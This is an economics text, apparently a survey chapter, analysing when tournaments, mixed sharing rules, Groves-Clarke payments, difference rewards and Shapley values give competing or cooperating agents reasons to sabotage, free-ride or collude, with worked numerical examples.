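An agent that works harder improves its position against all its rivals, while one that sabotages a single rival gains only against that rival, and the other contestants benefit without any effort of their own. For this reason Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. Under Münster's formulas, the return on sabotage among n evenly matched agents is 1/(n−1) of the return on effort, or one ninth in a field of ten.

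Adding agents to the worked example with k = 3 raises the best strength from 0.5 for two agents to 0.86 for four and 0.96 for ten, and raises the surplus per agent from $167 to $381 and $462. Even when sabotage is as easy as work (k = 1), four agents can produce a surplus of $200 each, while two can produce none. These figures assume enough luck to keep all the agents trying. A larger field also needs a larger prize, because each agent is less likely to be close to winning. With normally distributed luck, ten agents need about 1.8 times the prize gap that two agents need for the same strength.

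This protection disappears if a single act can damage every rival at once. An agent that brings down a server all its rivals depend on improves its relative position as much as it would by producing more itself, no matter how many rivals it has.

### Remedies and their costs

A smaller prize gap reduces sabotage, but usually reduces work as well. The tradeoff depends on the costs that agents face. In the final of Klunover's tournament, a smaller prize reduces the finalists' useful effort but not their sabotage. Each unit of work costs the same as the last, and a hawk sabotages until one more unit of damage costs as much as a unit of work, whatever the prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler consider the assumptions behind such results very restrictive. At the other extreme, Amegashie describes a model in which agents do not sabotage until the prize passes a threshold, and respond to any further increase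 only with more sabotage. Cutting a large prize back to the threshold would then reduce sabotage without reducing useful effort. An employer would need to know a lot about its staff to tell which case applied.

Considering outside candidates for a promotion reduces sabotage because insiders cannot easily sabotage someone who works elsewhere. Chen (2005), in *External Recruitment as an Incentive Device*, shows that work becomes more rewarding relative to sabotage, since an insider can beat an outsider only by performing better. But insiders are also less likely to be promoted, and Chan (1996), in *External Recruitment versus Internal Promotion*, argues that this weakens their reason to work. A bigger prize would restore it, but could also bring back office politics. Chan's alternative is to give insiders a head start, so that an outsider gets the job only by being clearly better.

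Penalties raise the cost of sabotage directly. If they increased k from 3 to 9 in the two-agent example, the employer could raise t to 0.8 and the surplus would more than double, to $356 per agent. The employer would have to pay for detection out of that gain. Often the harshest penalty available is to take away the saboteur's prize. Curry and Mongrain, who studied cheating in tournaments, found that passing the confiscated prize to another contestant strengthens the deterrent, because honest agents then have a chance of inheriting a prize and would lose that chance if they were caught cheating. Victims can also punish saboteurs by retaliating, but only if they know who attacked them and will meet them again, and retaliation can start a cycle of attacks.

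Choosing contestants who dislike sabotage would have a similar effect, since they find it more unpleasant to harm someone. But people who are more willing to sabotage have no reason to stay out of a contest meant for those who are less willing, and an interview is unlikely to identify them all.

Separating contestants makes sabotage harder. Münster points out that it also leaves them less sure whom to attack, so the prize is more likely to go to an able agent. The main drawback is that contestants can no longer help one another. Splitting a tournament into pairs is not a substitute for separating contestants, because semi-finalists still have a reason to interfere in the other semi-final.

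The timing of sabotage also matters. In a model by Kräkel, agents first help or harm each other, then see the result and decide how hard to work. An agent may help its opponent, because an unequal contest is less intense and both can work less. This reduces sabotage, but the organiser also gets less output.

Hiding interim standings protects the leader from sabotage, so agents can work hard from the start. Chowdhury and Gürtler regard this as perhaps the most important policy. But agents who work side by side can often judge each other's progress, and the winners of earlier contests are public knowledge. Occasionally bringing in new contestants of unknown ability helps restore uncertainty. Secrecy also deprives agents of feedback that can encourage them to work harder.

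Yumoto considered a final remedy, a contest in which everyone except the agent who finishes last receives the same prize. Each agent then needs only one rival to finish behind it, so it sabotages the weakest. This makes able agents safer and more willing to enter. In a contest with several rounds, agents also have a reason to work hard early, because falling behind makes them a target.

Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, analyse mixtures of the two schemes for three agents. When only the winner gets more than the others, agents tend to attack the stronger rival, which evens out their chances. When the gap between second and third place is large enough relative to the gap between first and second, they attack only the weaker rival, and the most able agent is more likely to win. How large the gap must be depends on how luck is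 distributed. Every agent in the model still attacks someone, so this remedy changes the target of the sabotage but doesn't stop it. If everyone but the last gets the same prize, agents who are in no danger of coming last also have little reason to work harder. A firm with a single vacancy can't use promotion as that prize, because it can't promote everyone but the last.

### When sabotage reduces waste

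In the cases so far, the rival's output had value. When effort is pure waste, as in Tullock's lobbying contests, sabotage can reduce the total loss under some conditions.

Suppose two lobbyists compete in a raffle for a favour worth 100, and each spends 25. One of them can spread a rumour beforehand that makes the other's effort count for only a quarter as much. As in the earlier raffle between unequal agents, both then spend 16, and the saboteur wins 80% of the time. Their total spending falls by 18, so the rumour reduces the total loss if it costs less than 18 to spread. But the saboteur's profit before paying for the rumour rises from 25 to 64, so the saboteur gains if the rumour costs less than 39. A rumour that costs between 18 and 39 therefore benefits the saboteur but increases the total loss.

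The benefit also disappears if both lobbyists can spread rumours. If a rumour costs 10, each lobbyist does better by spreading one, whatever the other does. When both do, they are evenly matched again and each spends 25 on lobbying. The 20 they spend on rumours raises the total loss from 50 to 70. Konrad likewise finds that the possibility of sabotage may increase both lobbying effort and dissipation.

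The effect of sabotage depends on how it works. In the rumour example, it makes the victim's effort less effective, which discourages effort. In the earlier tournament, it subtracts a fixed amount from the victim's output, and agents choose e = t however much sabotage they expect. This second kind of sabotage would add to the loss even if the output were worthless. Shinohara (2023), in *Sabotaging Teammates and Rent Dissipation in a Rent-Seeking Contest*, studies competing teams whose members can sabotage their own teammates, and finds that adding teams always increases dissipation, whereas adding members to each team can raise or lower it.

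Sabotage is easier to justify when the rival's effort does harm. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of a politician who exposes an opponent's lies. This damages the opponent's campaign, but it also gives voters better information and discourages lying.

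## Theory: when sharing credit for a joint result makes teammates rivals

In the software example, B gains $600 by destroying two of A's modules if the three agents split the client's payment in proportion to modules, and loses $400 if they split it equally. The agents could also divide a fraction α of the payment in proportion to modules and the rest equally. B's gain from the damage is then 600α − 400(1−α) dollars. This is zero at α = 0.4, where B receives $4,320 whether or not A's modules survive.

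The fraction α is the rule's relative weight. Teammates become rivals when α exceeds a threshold that depends on how fast the joint result grows with their contributions.

### The condition

Let yᵢ be agent i's contribution, meaning its effective input after any sabotage it has suffered, and let Y be the sum of the contributions of all n agents. Joint output is F(Y) = Y^β. The exponent β is the output elasticity, so a rise of 1% in total contributions raises joint output by β percent. Agent i receives

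α · (yᵢ/Y) · Y^β + (1−α) · Y^β / n

Now suppose a teammate contributes slightly more while yᵢ stays the same. The first term changes at the rate −α(1−β)yᵢY^(β−2), which is negative when β is below 1, because each unit of contribution is then worth less. The second term rises at the rate (1−α)βY^(β−1)/n. If all agents contribute equally, yᵢ is Y/n, and the two effects add up to

(β − α) · Y^(β−1) / n

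When a teammate's work raises total contributions by 1%, there is β percent more to divide. But agent i's share of the proportional part shrinks by 1%, and that part makes up a fraction α of its pay, so its pay changes by β − α percent. Each agent therefore benefits from its teammates' work if α is below β, but has a reason to sabotage them if α is above β, because it then gains when they contribute less.

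The difference between α and β also determines how hard agents work. One more unit from agent i adds βY^(β−1) to joint output. Each of the other n−1 agents receives (β−α)Y^(β−1)/n of that, and agent i keeps the rest. When α is below β, part of the value goes to teammates, so agent i works too little. When α is above β, agent i gains more than it adds, at its teammates' expense, so it works too much. When α equals β, agent i keeps exactly what it adds, so effort is efficient and the gain from sabotage is zero.

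A fixed prize is the case β = 0 and α = 1, so β − α reaches −1. If effort costs one per unit, the agents together spend (n−1)/n of the prize, as in Tullock's raffle. Dividing half of the prize equally would halve this waste, and dividing all of it equally would end it. Equal division has no drawback here, because effort adds nothing to the prize.

When β is above 1, returns are increasing: each unit of contribution makes the others more valuable, and agents free-ride even if all output is shared in proportion to contribution. Setting α equal to β would mean paying out more than the whole output in proportion to contribution and charging every agent an equal fee to cover the difference. Fabella (2000), in *Generalized sharing, membership size and Pareto efficiency in teams*, shows that a team of identical members whose effort is observable can also reach efficiency under increasing returns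 if its size can vary.

Larger groups weaken the motive to attack any one teammate. In a group of n agents, the return on lowering one teammate's contribution by a unit, divided by the return on raising one's own by a unit, is (α−β)/(nα+β−α). For a fixed prize this ratio is 1/(n−1), the same as in a tournament. With fully proportional sharing and β = ½, it is 1/3 for two agents and 1/19 for ten. In the group of ten, an act that lowers all nine teammates' contributions by a unit each has nine times the return of lowering one, or nearly half the return on raising one's own contribution by a unit.

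### An example with two agents

Take two agents whose joint output is the square root of their total contributions, so that β = ½. An agent's contribution is its labour l divided by one plus the sabotage s that it suffers. Labour costs l²/2 and sabotage costs s²/2. Each agent works and sabotages until the last bit of each costs as much as it brings in. When both agents do the same, this means

(1+2α) / (4√Y(1+s)) = l

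(2α−1)l / (4√Y(1+s)²) = s

The second equation has a positive solution only if α is above ½. Below that, sabotage would lower the saboteur's own pay, so s is zero.

| Relative weight α | Labour of each | Sabotage by each | Joint output | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.315 | 0 | 0.794 | 0.347 |
| 0.25 | 0.413 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.369 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0.569 | 0.061 | 1.036 | 0.354 |
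| 1 | 0.631 | 0.119 | 1.062 | 0.325 |

At α = ½, for instance, each agent receives half of an output of 1 and spends 0.125 on labour, which leaves 0.375. At α = 1, each receives 0.531 but spends 0.199 on labour and 0.007 on sabotage.

Fully proportional sharing produces the most output but leaves both agents worst off. An organiser who looked only at output would choose it and might never notice the sabotage, because overwork more than makes up for the damage. If sabotage were impossible, the payoff at α = 1 would be 0.358. Overwork therefore causes about a third of the loss in payoff relative to the best rule, and sabotage causes the rest. About a fifth of the loss from sabotage comes from the effort of carrying it out, and the rest comes from lost output.

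If sabotage were three times as effective, so that an agent's contribution was l/(1+3s), output at α = 1 would fall to 0.839 and each agent's payoff to 0.243, well below what equal sharing gives. The best weight would still be ½, because the condition α = β does not depend on the cost or effectiveness of sabotage. An organiser can therefore find the best weight without knowing either.

Under equal sharing, each agent in the table loses 7% of the best payoff. The loss grows quickly with the size of the group, because each agent keeps only 1/n of the value it adds. With the same costs and elasticity, each agent loses 40% in a group of ten and 71% in a group of a hundred. Under fully proportional sharing without sabotage, the losses are 13% and 16%. A large group that can reliably prevent sabotage but can't find the right mixture therefore does much better to divide everything in proportion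 than equally.

### Cooperatives and the degree of merit

Mixed sharing rules came from the study of cooperatives, whose members jointly own an enterprise and divide what it produces. Members who do much of the work prefer proportional sharing, while the others prefer equal sharing. In 1966 Amartya Sen showed that a particular mixture of the two leads identical members to work the efficient amount. Sen meant the mixture to correct free-riding and overwork. He did not consider sabotage, but the mixture also removes the motive for it.

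Economists who study cooperatives often call α the degree of meritocracy. Beviá and Corchón (2018), in *Meritocracy, efficiency, incentives and voting in cooperative production*, list three things that limit it. Too much weight on merit makes members work more than is good for the group, and it encourages sabotage. Members may also vote for an inefficient rule because it pays them more.

*On the endogenous determination of the degree of meritocracy in large cooperatives* (Torregrosa, 2018) analyses a model in which workers first choose the mixture by simple majority and then decide how much to work. Such a vote can produce a bad rule. In the software example, once the modules are written, A and B both receive more under proportional sharing than under equal sharing, because both have contributed more than the average. They would outvote C and choose α = 1. If they expect that rule before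 the work is finished, each has a reason to damage the other's modules. In a group where a few stars do most of the work, most members contribute less than the average and may vote for too much equality instead.

### Unequal teammates

Under either of the pure rules, unequal agents still agree about whether they want their teammates to do well. Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Joint Production Games and Share Functions*, consider a fishing ground where each boat's share of the catch equals its share of the total labour, and each additional unit of labour adds less to the catch. If one fisher becomes more productive and works more, the others are worse off. If a quota restricts the fishers who work most, the unrestricted fishers gain. Both results reverse when each fisher instead receives a fixed share of the catch. The proofs allow the fishers' preferences to differ. The model does not include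 sabotage, but it shows who would benefit from it.

Under a mixed rule, unequal agents can disagree. Let m be an agent's contribution divided by the group's average. Repeating the earlier calculation without assuming equal contributions shows that the agent gains from a teammate's loss when

α > β / (β + m(1−β))

The right-hand side equals β for an average contributor, whose m is 1. It is lower for an agent that contributes twice the average, and is one third when β = ½. The largest contributors are therefore the first to gain from sabotage as α rises. They own most of the units that lose value when others contribute more, but their part of the equal pool is no larger than anyone else's.

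To see the size of the effect, suppose that losing any two of the software agents' ten modules would cut the client's payment from $12,000 to $10,800.

| Agent | Modules | Gain from destroying two of a teammate's modules, α = 1 | Loss from doing so, α = 0 | Sabotage pays if α exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $750 | $400 | 0.35 |
| B | 4 | $600 | $400 | 0.40 |
| C | 1 | $150 | $400 | 0.73 |

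A weight of 0.4 would leave B indifferent, but A would gain $60 by destroying B's work. To keep all three agents from sabotage, the group has to set the weight low enough to deter A. The most able agents are usually the victims of sabotage in a tournament, but here they are also the most likely to commit it.

*Rational Sabotage in Cooperative Production with Heterogeneous Agents* (Beviá and Corchón, 2006) introduced sabotage into this setting. It establishes necessary and sufficient conditions for an equilibrium without sabotage, which depend jointly on the technology, the agents' relative productivity and the degree of meritocracy. Other things equal, more meritocratic rules give agents more reason to sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that, besides the effort it takes, sabotage has an indirect cost in this model, because the saboteur gets a larger share of a smaller total. Raising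 α moves money from the equal pool, where the saboteur bears this cost without gaining share, to the proportional pool, where the larger share can outweigh it.

The result about effort also fails when agents are unequal. At α = β, agents that contribute more than average work slightly too little, because their extra work lowers the value of their own earlier contributions. Those that contribute less than average work slightly too much. Both errors are small in a large group where no agent contributes a noticeable part of the total, so α = β is then close to efficient. In small groups the problem is harder to avoid. *Cooperative Production and Efficiency* (2009) identifies the sharing rule that is efficient for unequal agents and finds that it differs from Sen's. The paper also proves that, for a large class of rules, agents reach an efficient outcome only under constant returns (β = 1), where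 each agent could produce just as much alone and has no reason to produce jointly.

### When nobody knows the elasticity

To set α = β, an organiser has to know β, which may change as the work proceeds. The condition holds for joint output of any shape if β is replaced by the local elasticity, which is the value of one more unit of contribution divided by the average value of the units so far. The ten software modules are worth $1,200 each on average. If an eleventh would add only $200, the local elasticity is about 0.17. It may have been above 1 early in the project, when each new module made the others usable. If so, a rule that divides half of the payment in proportion to contributions would have given the agents reason to welcome each other's help at first, but would have made them rivals by the end.

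Setting α too high can do more harm than setting it too low. In the two-agent example, where the right weight is 0.5, a weight of 0.25 lowers each agent's payoff by less than 2% from its maximum. A weight of 0.75 lowers it by nearly 6%, or by 22% if sabotage is three times as effective. A small group that is unsure of β should therefore lean towards equality. This advice does not carry over to larger groups, where free-riding is worse and sabotaging a single teammate achieves less. For ten agents who bear a separate cost for each teammate they sabotage, either error lowers the payoff by about 6% when sabotage has its original strength.

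The model also assumes that only the sum of the contributions matters, so one agent's work can replace another's. When each task depends on the previous one, even fully proportional sharing can be safe, because an agent that sabotages one step also ruins its own reward. The risk of sabotage is greatest for work that teammates could easily do without.

### When nobody can measure contributions

Proportional sharing requires a measure of each agent's contribution. The rules described so far count contributions after sabotage, so a victim loses credit for work that someone else has spoiled. If the organiser could observe labour directly and share out the proportional part according to each agent's labour, sabotage would lower the total without changing anyone's share, and nobody would gain from it. Agents would still have a motive to overwork. But labour is often harder to observe than its results,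 and an organiser who measures it in hours rewards slow workers.

Agents can also try to influence the measure itself. Suppose they receive credit in proportion to the effort they put into claiming it in meetings and progress reports, and this effort adds nothing to output. The share α of output that is divided proportionally then becomes a fixed prize in a Tullock raffle, and the agents spend effort worth α(n−1)/n of joint output competing for it. For two agents with α = ½, this is a quarter of their output. A mixture can therefore be very wasteful when agents can inflate the measure, even if it would be efficient with accurate measurement.

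If the group has no usable measure, α has to be zero and the group bears the loss from free-riding. Holmstrom's analysis of teams starts from this situation. Because many real partnerships use equal shares, several authors ask whether they might nevertheless be the best choice. Bartling and von Siemens (2010), in *Equal Sharing Rules in Partnerships*, argue that they can be when partners dislike inequality. *Equal Output Sharing in Teams with Heterogeneous Agents* instead identifies production technologies, or ways of combining the members' work, for which equal sharing is optimal even though their costs and productivity differ. It finds that equal sharing is typically not optimal in other cases.

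### Equal pay for unequal work

A different argument for equal pay applies when a manager can't measure contributions but can still decide later to pay one agent more than another. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2008) studies two agents who work on a project that either succeeds or fails. Each agent adds to the probability of success, and the manager pays them only if it succeeds. Each can also make the other's work easier or harder, within limits and at no cost to itself. For example, a scientist in a drug company can share interim findings with a colleague or withhold them.

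If the manager fixes both payments in advance, the agents help each other as much as they can, since each wants the project to succeed. But over a long project the manager may learn who is more capable and adjust pay accordingly. An agent that has made its colleague's work harder then looks like the cheaper source of success, so the manager relies on it more and offers it more money to work harder. Bose and colleagues prove that when the manager sets pay after the agents have helped or hindered each other, both sabotage each other as much as they can, and neither ends up ahead if they are equally able.

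This happens even though no formula links pay to relative results. The manager doesn't want a contest, but creates one by responding sensibly to the agents' apparent abilities. In terms of the earlier model, the manager behaves as if α were zero until the agents have acted, and then discriminates between them.

The remedy is to promise both agents equal pay without fixing the amount. The manager can still adjust pay as the labour market changes, but an agent can no longer raise its pay relative to its colleague's. Each agent then gains only by making success more likely, and again gives as much help as it can. Such a promise is easier to keep than a promise of exact wages, because laws and social norms in many countries already require equal pay for comparable work.

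The promise of equal pay raises the manager's profit more when the agents could do each other more harm. In the paper's main numerical example, success is worth 4, and a cost parameter measures how hard each agent finds the work. Help can lower the parameter to 8. If sabotage can raise it to 9, the promise increases the manager's profit from 2.289 to 2.381, or by 4%. If sabotage can raise it to 16, the gain is about 26%. When the two agents have the same range of possible costs, the promise also benefits both of them.

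Bose and colleagues prove that, even when the agents differ in ability, the manager gains from the promise whenever their ranges of possible costs overlap, even slightly. The manager can also gain when the ranges do not overlap. In one example, the abler agent's cost parameter lies between 8.0 and 8.2 and the other's between 9.8 and 10.0, and the promise raises the manager's profit from 2.287 to 2.303. The weaker agent gains too, but the abler agent's payment for success falls from 0.525 to 0.5, and its profit falls from 0.348 to 0.334 even though it now receives help. The model leaves out the possibility that the abler agent might look for another job.

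Equal pay is less useful when each agent's work makes the other's more effective, as in a variant of the model. If this effect is strong enough, sabotage hurts the saboteur more than it helps, and the agents help each other under any rule. A promise of equal pay would then only prevent the manager from getting more work out of the abler agent. Equal pay is more useful when the agents can replace one another, because this makes sabotage more attractive, as it does under proportional sharing.

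The case for strictly equal pay is weaker than it looks because it assumes that sabotage takes no effort and carries no risk of discovery. If sabotage does involve effort or risk, Bose and colleagues expect that a manager might do better by capping the difference in pay at a small amount. Agents would then gain too little from sabotage for it to be worthwhile, and the manager could still pay the more able agent somewhat more. Bose and colleagues leave the size of the best cap for later work, along with the case of more than two agents, in which an agent might help some teammates and sabotage others.

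## Theory: paying each agent for what it adds

Holmstrom studied teams in which each member chooses its effort privately and everyone sees only the joint output. He proved that efficient effort cannot be an equilibrium under any rule that always divides exactly this output among two or more members.

An agent works efficiently if it loses a dollar whenever its own slacking costs the group a dollar. But nobody knows who slacked, so every member has to lose a dollar. In a team of ten, total pay must then fall by $10 when output falls by $1. A rule that pays out exactly what the team produces can cut total pay by only $1. Sudden penalties don't help, because if one member loses a bonus under such a rule when the team misses a target, the money has to go to another member, who then gains from the failure.

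Letting some money leave the team solves this problem. In the earlier example, two agents' joint output is the square root of their total contributions. Efficient work is 0.5 units of labour each, which costs each agent 0.125 and produces an output of 1. Suppose an outsider pays each agent 0.45 if output reaches 1 and nothing otherwise, and keeps the rest. Neither agent then gains by slacking while the other works. Holmstrom argues that this gives firms whose owners are partly separate from the workforce an advantage over partnerships that share everything among their members.

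The scheme has two weaknesses. If one agent does nothing, the other would have to spend 0.5 on labour to reach the target alone, so both agents doing nothing is also an equilibrium. The outsider receives 0.1 when the team succeeds but nearly 1 when it just misses, so it could profitably bribe an agent with 0.5 to fall slightly short.

Holmstrom's theorem covers only rules based on joint output alone, so using more information is another way around it. *How to share it out* (2017) describes a rule that always pays out the whole output and still leads to efficient effort, for instance by using a ranking of the partners' efforts. *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* makes the team that contributes least pay the team that contributes most, in proportion to the difference. This makes the efficient contribution each member's best choice whatever the others do. Both solutions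 prevent free-riding by making agents compete, which can bring back sabotage. Under the transfer between teams, lowering the rival team's contribution by one unit improves a team's transfer as much as raising its own by one unit.

### Groves and Clarke payments

An organiser can also pay every agent the full joint output minus a fixed fee. An agent that adds a dollar to output then receives a dollar more, however large the team. With a fee of 0.5 each, both agents in the example choose the efficient amount of labour and their pay adds up to 1. If output were 0.9, they would receive 0.4 each and the outsider would keep 0.1. If output were 1.1, they would receive 0.6 each and the outsider would have to add 0.1.

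The agents can exploit this together. Each extra dollar of output earns the pair two dollars, so they would profit from secretly spending $1.50 of their own money to buy a dollar's worth of work from outside.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, applied the same principle to a company whose head office depends on reports from its divisions. Suppose head office has one machine to allocate. Division 1 would earn 60 with it, and division 2 would earn 100. If each manager keeps only the division's own profit, manager 1 has a reason to claim 120 to get the machine. Groves instead pays each manager the division's own profit plus what head office expects the other divisions to earn, minus a constant. Ignoring the constant, manager 1 then receives 100 for telling the truth and 60 for lying. Head office doesn't need to check the reports or even know how accurate they are.

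In Groves's model, giving each manager a share of the company's profit also works, because the managers' decisions require no effort. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* (1984) adds effort to the model. A reinterpreted version of Groves's payments still works when there is no uncertainty, but profit sharing generally fails. It may even lead a manager to misinform head office so as to change how much capital the division gets and then work less.

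Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, proposed a related scheme for goods that everyone can use whether or not they pay. People tend to understate what such a good is worth to them in order to contribute less. Clarke's charge has a fixed part, which a person cannot alter by misstating demand, and a variable part, which depends on how much the person's stated demand changes the amount supplied. As *Incentive-based Decentralization* explains, the principle is to charge people for what their choices cost everyone else, or pay them for any benefit to others.

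Suppose agents A, B and C must decide whether to replace a shared software library. The change would cost A $200 and B $100 in extra work, and save C $350. The group would gain $50 overall, so it should replace the library. Without C, the others would keep the old library, so C pays the $300 that the change costs them and gains $50 after the payment. A and B pay nothing because neither changes the decision. The $300 has to leave the group, because if A and B received it, each could increase C's payment by exaggerating its own loss.

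Clarke's scheme also tends to collect more than it needs, and he recognised that participants might collude to recover the excess. He thought the temptation was small because, under simplifying assumptions, with more than ten participants and a typical error of 10% in the prices initially assigned to them, the excess is at most 0.05% of the cost. But agents can also collude to change the decision. If A and B both claim that the new library would cost them $1,000, the group keeps the old one. Neither pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have blocked the change.

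### Difference rewards

A difference reward gives each agent the joint result minus an estimate of what that result would have been without that agent. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, use it to control traffic in computer networks. They call it the "wonderful life utility", after Frank Capra's film.

Paying agents for their own results can harm everyone, even when the joint result is the sum of those results. In one example, six travellers split evenly between two roads, and each journey has a cost of 83. After a shortcut opens between the roads, each traveller picks the route with the lowest cost to themselves, and the cost of every journey rises to 92. The first traveller to use the shortcut lowers their own cost by 2 but raises the combined cost of the other five by 28. A difference reward would count both effects, so that traveller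 would have no reason to use the shortcut.

Let G be the joint result, zᵢ what agent i does and z₋ᵢ what everyone else does. The difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − G(c, z₋ᵢ)

where c is a fixed stand-in for the agent's action, such as doing nothing. The subtracted term is the baseline. If agent i cannot influence z₋ᵢ, the baseline stays the same whatever the agent does. Any action that raises the joint result by a dollar then raises the agent's reward by a dollar, and any action that lowers one lowers the other. This is the whole proof that the agent's interest matches the group's, and it works for any fixed baseline.

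A common reward, which gives each agent G itself, matches their interests too, but it is noisy. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare it to stock options, which motivate people better in small companies because employees of a large one can hardly see how their work affects the share price. If G is the sum of 100 agents' work, and each agent's part varies independently and by the same amount, an agent's own work accounts for 1% of the variation in a common reward but all of the variation in its difference reward. The signal is usually even clearer if the stand-in acts much as the agent does on average, instead of doing nothing.

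In the two-agent example, the pair produces 1 and either agent alone would produce 0.707, so each receives a difference reward of 0.293. Each agent chooses the efficient amount of effort, because its reward rises by everything its extra work adds. But the rewards total only 0.586, so an outsider has to keep the other 0.414 or hand it back in payments that do not depend on what the agents do. If the product were worthless without both agents, each would receive the full 1, and the outsider would pay 2 for an output of 1.

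Difference rewards also allow collusion. If agent 2 stops working and agent 1 works as before, agent 1's reward rises to 0.707, since it now produces all the output. Together they earn more than before for half the work, while output falls from 1 to 0.707.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides the whole output, so it needs no outsider. Imagine that the agents join the group one at a time, and credit each with the increase in output when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With two agents there are only two orders, so agent 1's value is

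½ · F(y₁) + ½ · [F(y₁ + y₂) − F(y₂)]

When each agent contributes 0.5, agent 1 adds 0.707 if it joins first and 0.293 if it joins last, so its credit is the average, 0.5. Agents who add the same amount to every group receive the same credit, and an agent that never adds anything receives none. If an agent's credit for two separate tasks together must also equal the sum of its credits for each, averaging over the joining orders is the only rule that divides the whole output and has these properties.

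The incentive to work is nearly efficient here. Half of an agent's credit depends on what it would produce alone, and with diminishing returns, a unit of work adds more value when the agent works alone than when it works in the group. Each agent therefore supplies 0.567 units of labour instead of the efficient 0.5, which leaves its payoff less than 1% below the best possible. With increasing returns, agents work too little because their teammates receive part of the extra value.

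The Shapley value requires much more information than a difference reward. An organiser has to estimate what every possible subgroup would have produced, which means 1,024 groups for ten agents and over a billion for thirty. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes sampling some of the orders in which agents could join the group instead. The organiser also has to decide what a missing agent would have done. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides credit among one agent's successive actions and shows that the credit depends on this kind of choice. Comparing an action with random behaviour measures something different from comparing it with what the agent usually does.

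*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) analyses when players gain by merging under the Shapley value. Suppose a client pays $1,200 if any two of three agents do a task. Each agent's Shapley value is $400. If A and B merge into a single agent, they no longer need C and receive $1,200 instead of $800. If the task needs all three agents, merging reduces the pair's credit from $800 to $600, and an agent would gain by posing as two agents.

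### When the record includes the damage

The argument for difference rewards assumes that an agent cannot influence what the others contribute, an assumption that sabotage violates. Suppose agent 1 cuts agent 2's contribution from 0.5 to 0.25, so that the total falls to 0.75 and output to 0.866. The organiser can compute agent 1's credit against a baseline that removes only agent 1's contribution and leaves agent 2's at 0.25, or against one that also removes the sabotage and restores agent 2's contribution to 0.5.

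| | No sabotage | Sabotage, damaged record | Sabotage, repaired baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint output | 1 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Agent 1's difference reward | 0.293 | 0.366 | 0.159 |
| Agent 1's Shapley value | 0.500 | 0.537 | 0.433 |

With the damaged record, agent 1 gains from the sabotage under both rules, because agent 2 now seems able to produce only 0.5 alone instead of 0.707, and so agent 1 appears to add more. With the repaired baseline, agent 1's difference reward falls by 0.134, the full damage it did. Its Shapley value falls by only half as much, and agent 2, the victim, loses the other half. Repairing the baseline therefore removes the motive for sabotage under either rule, but the Shapley value deters it less.

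The same problem arises whenever credit depends on realised contributions. Let F′ be the value of one more unit of contribution. When agent 2 contributes slightly more, agent 1's difference reward changes at the rate

F′(Y) − F′(Y − y₁)

and its Shapley value in a group of two changes at half that rate. With diminishing returns, F′ is lower at the larger total, so the change is negative and agent 1 gains when agent 2 contributes less. With increasing returns it is positive. In general, credit computed from realised contributions makes substitutes rivals and complements allies. Agents are substitutes if each one's work makes the other's less valuable, and complements if it makes the other's more valuable. This is a derivation from the definitions, not an experimental finding, and it assumes that agents care only about their credit. For output of the form Y^β, the dividing line is β = 1, as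 it is under fully proportional sharing.

The incentive to sabotage is strongest when one agent's work is a backup for another's. Suppose A and B have each written a working version of a module worth $1,200. Each has a difference reward of zero, because the client would still have the other's version. If A deletes B's version, A's difference reward rises to $1,200 and its Shapley value rises from $600 to $1,200, although the client loses nothing for now. A group that keeps spare versions in case one fails would therefore give its members a reason to delete each other's work. If a programmer's code is useless until a tester has checked it, the programmer has the opposite incentive, because it gains when the tester does well.

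The damaged record shows that sabotage can raise an agent's share of Shapley credit even though it shrinks the total to be divided. Yang and colleagues argue that the smaller total rules this out, but their procedure is safer than their argument. To estimate what a group would have done without an agent, they replay the run up to that agent's first turn and let the others continue from there. In the example, agent 2 would contribute 0.5 again and agent 1's value would fall to 0.433. But replaying one run does not undo damage from earlier ones, such as a fault that B left in a shared library last week. Yang and colleagues also suggest saving computation by using a small model to predict credit, but a model trained only on finished records might reward sabotage again.

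Wolpert and Tumer's theorem deals with influence by requiring the baseline to fix everything the agent can affect. If agent 1 can affect agent 2's work, the organiser can set both contributions to zero in the baseline. Agent 1's difference reward is then the joint output, which falls from 1 to 0.866 after the sabotage. This makes sabotage unprofitable, but it also turns the difference reward back into a common reward, with all its noise. The more agents can affect each other's work, the less an organiser gains from this kind of difference reward.

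A compromise is to account for only the main effects. In their network model, Wolpert and Tumer leave out how one router's decisions change what other routers learn. They argue that ignoring minor effects can even help by making the signal clearer. This is sensible when the side effects just happen to be small, but when agents can sabotage each other, training may favour whichever harmful effects the baseline leaves out.

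### Comparing the rules

A fixed individual standard avoids the baseline problem, but agents' rewards still depend on shared luck. Holmstrom concluded that comparing agents is useful only for the information it provides, and that competition has no value in itself. If an organiser can measure shared luck separately, adjusting the standard for it is safer than ranking the agents. For example, the organiser could use a program that none of the agents can change to measure how much a faulty compiler slowed everyone down.

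The table assumes that agents care only about their own reward. It treats common reward as money, so each agent gets an equal share of the joint output.

| Rule | Free-riding | Sabotage | Information needed | Budget | Openness to collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common reward | Severe in large groups | Does not pay | Joint result | Balances | Low, unless agents can fake the joint result |
| Mixed shares | None at the right weight, if agents are alike | Pays if the weight is too high | Joint result, contributions and output elasticity | Balances | Allies can overstate each other's contributions |
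| Difference rewards | None | Pays between substitutes if the baseline includes the damage | Joint result with and without each agent | Surplus for substitutes, deficit for complements | Substitutes gain if one stands aside |
| Shapley values | Some with increasing returns, overwork with diminishing returns | Pays between substitutes if the baseline includes the damage | Result of every possible subgroup | Balances | Merging or splitting can pay |
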